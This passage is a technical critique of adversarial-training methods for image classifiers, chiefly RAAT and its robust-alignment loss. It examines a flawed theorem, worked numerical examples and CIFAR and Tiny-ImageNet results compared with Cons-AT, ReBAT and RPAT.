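All four have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than standard AT, so the table does not show that either side improves robustness. The figures come from different papers and vary greatly. For a PreAct-ResNet-18, a very similar network, another table in the same paper lists MAIL at 46.50% clean accuracy and 16.70% accuracy under AutoAttack.

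*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to demand less consistency. It proves that, for a simple linear classifier, an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. Suppose two images have scores of 1 and 4 in favour of the correct class, and the attack lowers each score by 1. The probability of the wrong class rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the first image, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the second.

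Lee and colleagues then ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model misclassified them, and tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest through adversarial training. After the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise, and test robust accuracy fell rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. They conclude that the model memorises the hard images, and report that removing these images can improve robustness. Because the right number to remove is difficult to find, they instead keep them and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

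### Weaker attacks on boundary images

Wang and colleagues tested the size of the perturbation directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with standard adversarial training, but did not attack misclassified images. They called an image a boundary image if the model classified it correctly but an attack of 0.8/255, one tenth the usual size, could make the model misclassify it. They reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary images or for all the other correctly classified ones.

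Reducing the perturbation size for boundary images had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for the other images greatly lowered robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues show these results as training curves without giving numbers.

The experiment suggests that a full attack on boundary images lowers clean accuracy and adds little robustness. But the two groups probably differ greatly in size. An attack of 0.8/255 changes each value by less than one brightness level, so it may succeed on only a small share of the training images. Changing how a model trains on a few images would have little effect even if each mattered as much as any other image. The MART experiments avoided this problem by comparing equally large groups of misclassified and correctly classified images.

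Wang and colleagues also conclude that changing the weights of boundary images has little effect on robustness. Their experiment changed only the perturbations, so it doesn't test the weighting proposed in GAIRAT and MAIL.

### Consistent predictions and changing representations

Wang and colleagues generalize from the experiment by distinguishing a model's prediction from what they call its perception, the internal representation the network computes from the image. Robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same inside the ball. In their view, the representation should still change with the perturbation, particularly near the boundary, so that the network can learn from the differences between altered versions of the image.

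They define this goal, robust alignment, for an image x, an adversarial example x′ and the perturbation Δ = x′ − x. If h(x) is the output of any layer, then for every μ between 0 and 1,

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x′) − h(x) )

The representation has to move in a straight line at a constant rate as the perturbation grows. For example, if one internal value is 2 for the original image and 4 for the adversarial example, it must be 3 when half the perturbation is present.

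This condition doesn't express the idea behind it, because it requires neither a changing representation nor a stable prediction. A representation that never changes satisfies it, since both sides are then zero. The constant classifier is perfectly aligned, and so is any linear classifier, even one whose prediction changes as soon as an attacker adds a tenth of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues call the condition a conceptual definition rather than a training objective, and add in words that the final label should stay the same.

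### A loss on blended views

Their training loss uses two augmented views of an image, x₁ and x₂, and their adversarial examples, x₁′ and x₂′. It blends the attacked images pixel by pixel and compares the model's prediction for the blend with the same blend of the clean predictions:

JS( p(βx₁′ + (1 − β)x₂′), βp(x₁) + (1 − β)p(x₂) )

Suppose β = 0.5 and the clean predictions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The target is then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the model predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the blended attacked image, the loss is 0.025. Cons-AT would instead compare the predictions for the two attacked views directly.

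Training draws β afresh from a distribution that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and about 28% of the draws fall within 0.1 of either end. At β = 1, the loss compares the prediction for an attacked view with the prediction for the same view before the attack, as in TRADES but with JS in place of KL. The loss therefore still trains the model to keep its probabilities constant inside the ball, and it does not reward changes in the representation.

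The full method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), adds this loss to cross-entropy on attacked images and uses the weaker attack for boundary images. It applies the blended loss only to images that the model classifies correctly, whereas MART weights consistency more heavily on misclassified images. As written, RAAT's objective also uses the weaker attack for misclassified images, because an attack of any size counts as successful on an image that the model already gets wrong.

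### The problem with Theorem 2

Wang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem. In a version with squared distance, they state that it equals

( Σ from k = 2 of (b − bᵏ)/k! · D_k(Δ) )²

plus a remainder inside the brackets, as ε goes to zero. Here b is the second view's share of the blend, and D_k(Δ) is the k-th derivative of the model's output applied to Δ. They conclude that the loss regularises derivatives of all orders and so makes the model follow small changes in the input.

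The statement defines Δ as the adversarial perturbation, but in the proof Δ is the difference between the two clean views, because the proof substitutes those views into a theorem about blending two ordinary inputs. The proof then lets ε go to zero, which removes the attack and leaves only the clean views.

The choice of Δ matters. Suppose a model takes one input, x, and outputs x², the views are 0 and 1, and b = 0.5. The output for the blend is 0.25 and the blend of the outputs is 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.0625. The formula gives the same value if Δ is the difference between the views, which is 1. If Δ is a perturbation of 0.01, the formula gives less than a billionth, while the actual loss stays near 0.06.

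With Δ corrected, the theorem describes how the model behaves between two clean views and doesn't cover attacks of a realistic size. Its sum also starts at the second derivative, so the loss doesn't directly limit the first, which determines how fast the output changes under a very small perturbation. For example, a model with output 100x has zero loss on blended clean views despite its steep slope. The case for the method therefore has to come from its results.

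### Results for RAAT and RPAT

Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with their own re-run of Cons-AT. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255 and averaged over three runs. The last column shows RAAT's change in clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Cons-AT | RAAT | Change | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 47.72 ± 0.22% | 47.94 ± 0.25% | +0.22 | +0.27 |
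| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.83 ± 0.37% | 51.76 ± 0.24% | +0.93 | +0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.39 ± 0.30% | 25.65 ± 0.26% | +0.26 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 27.74 ± 0.31% | 27.81 ± 0.15% | +0.07 | −0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 17.60 ± 0.23% | 17.88 ± 0.12% | +0.28 | +0.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 20.64 ± 0.22% | 21.30 ± 0.14% | +0.66 | −0.80 |

RAAT was ahead in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.4 points, which would rarely happen by chance. But the first difference, 47.94% against 47.72%, is no larger than the spread between runs, and clean accuracy fell in two of the six. The gain again looked larger under weaker attacks, at 1.7 points under CW and 1.8 under PGD-100 in the first comparison.

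Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, which includes parameter averaging. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18, the combination scored 51.65% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.72% for ReBAT alone, and clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 27.60% to 28.08%. They report no spread for these results. The robust accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is about half a point when measured against the 51.13% that *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reports for ReBAT.

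The idea of a changing representation comes from RPAT, which Wang and Liu presented at ICCV 2025. They argued that training too thoroughly on hard adversarial examples damages the decision boundary, and encouraged the model's perception to change smoothly with the perturbation. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, RPAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.75%, only 0.03 points above ReBAT's, and its clean accuracy was 0.18 points higher. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was also 0.03 points higher.

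RAAT's larger gain could come from the weaker attacks on boundary images, from the blended loss or from both. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, each part improved clean and robust accuracy on its own. Neither result shows that the network's representations became more aligned, because Wang and colleagues do not report how closely the trained networks meet their definition.
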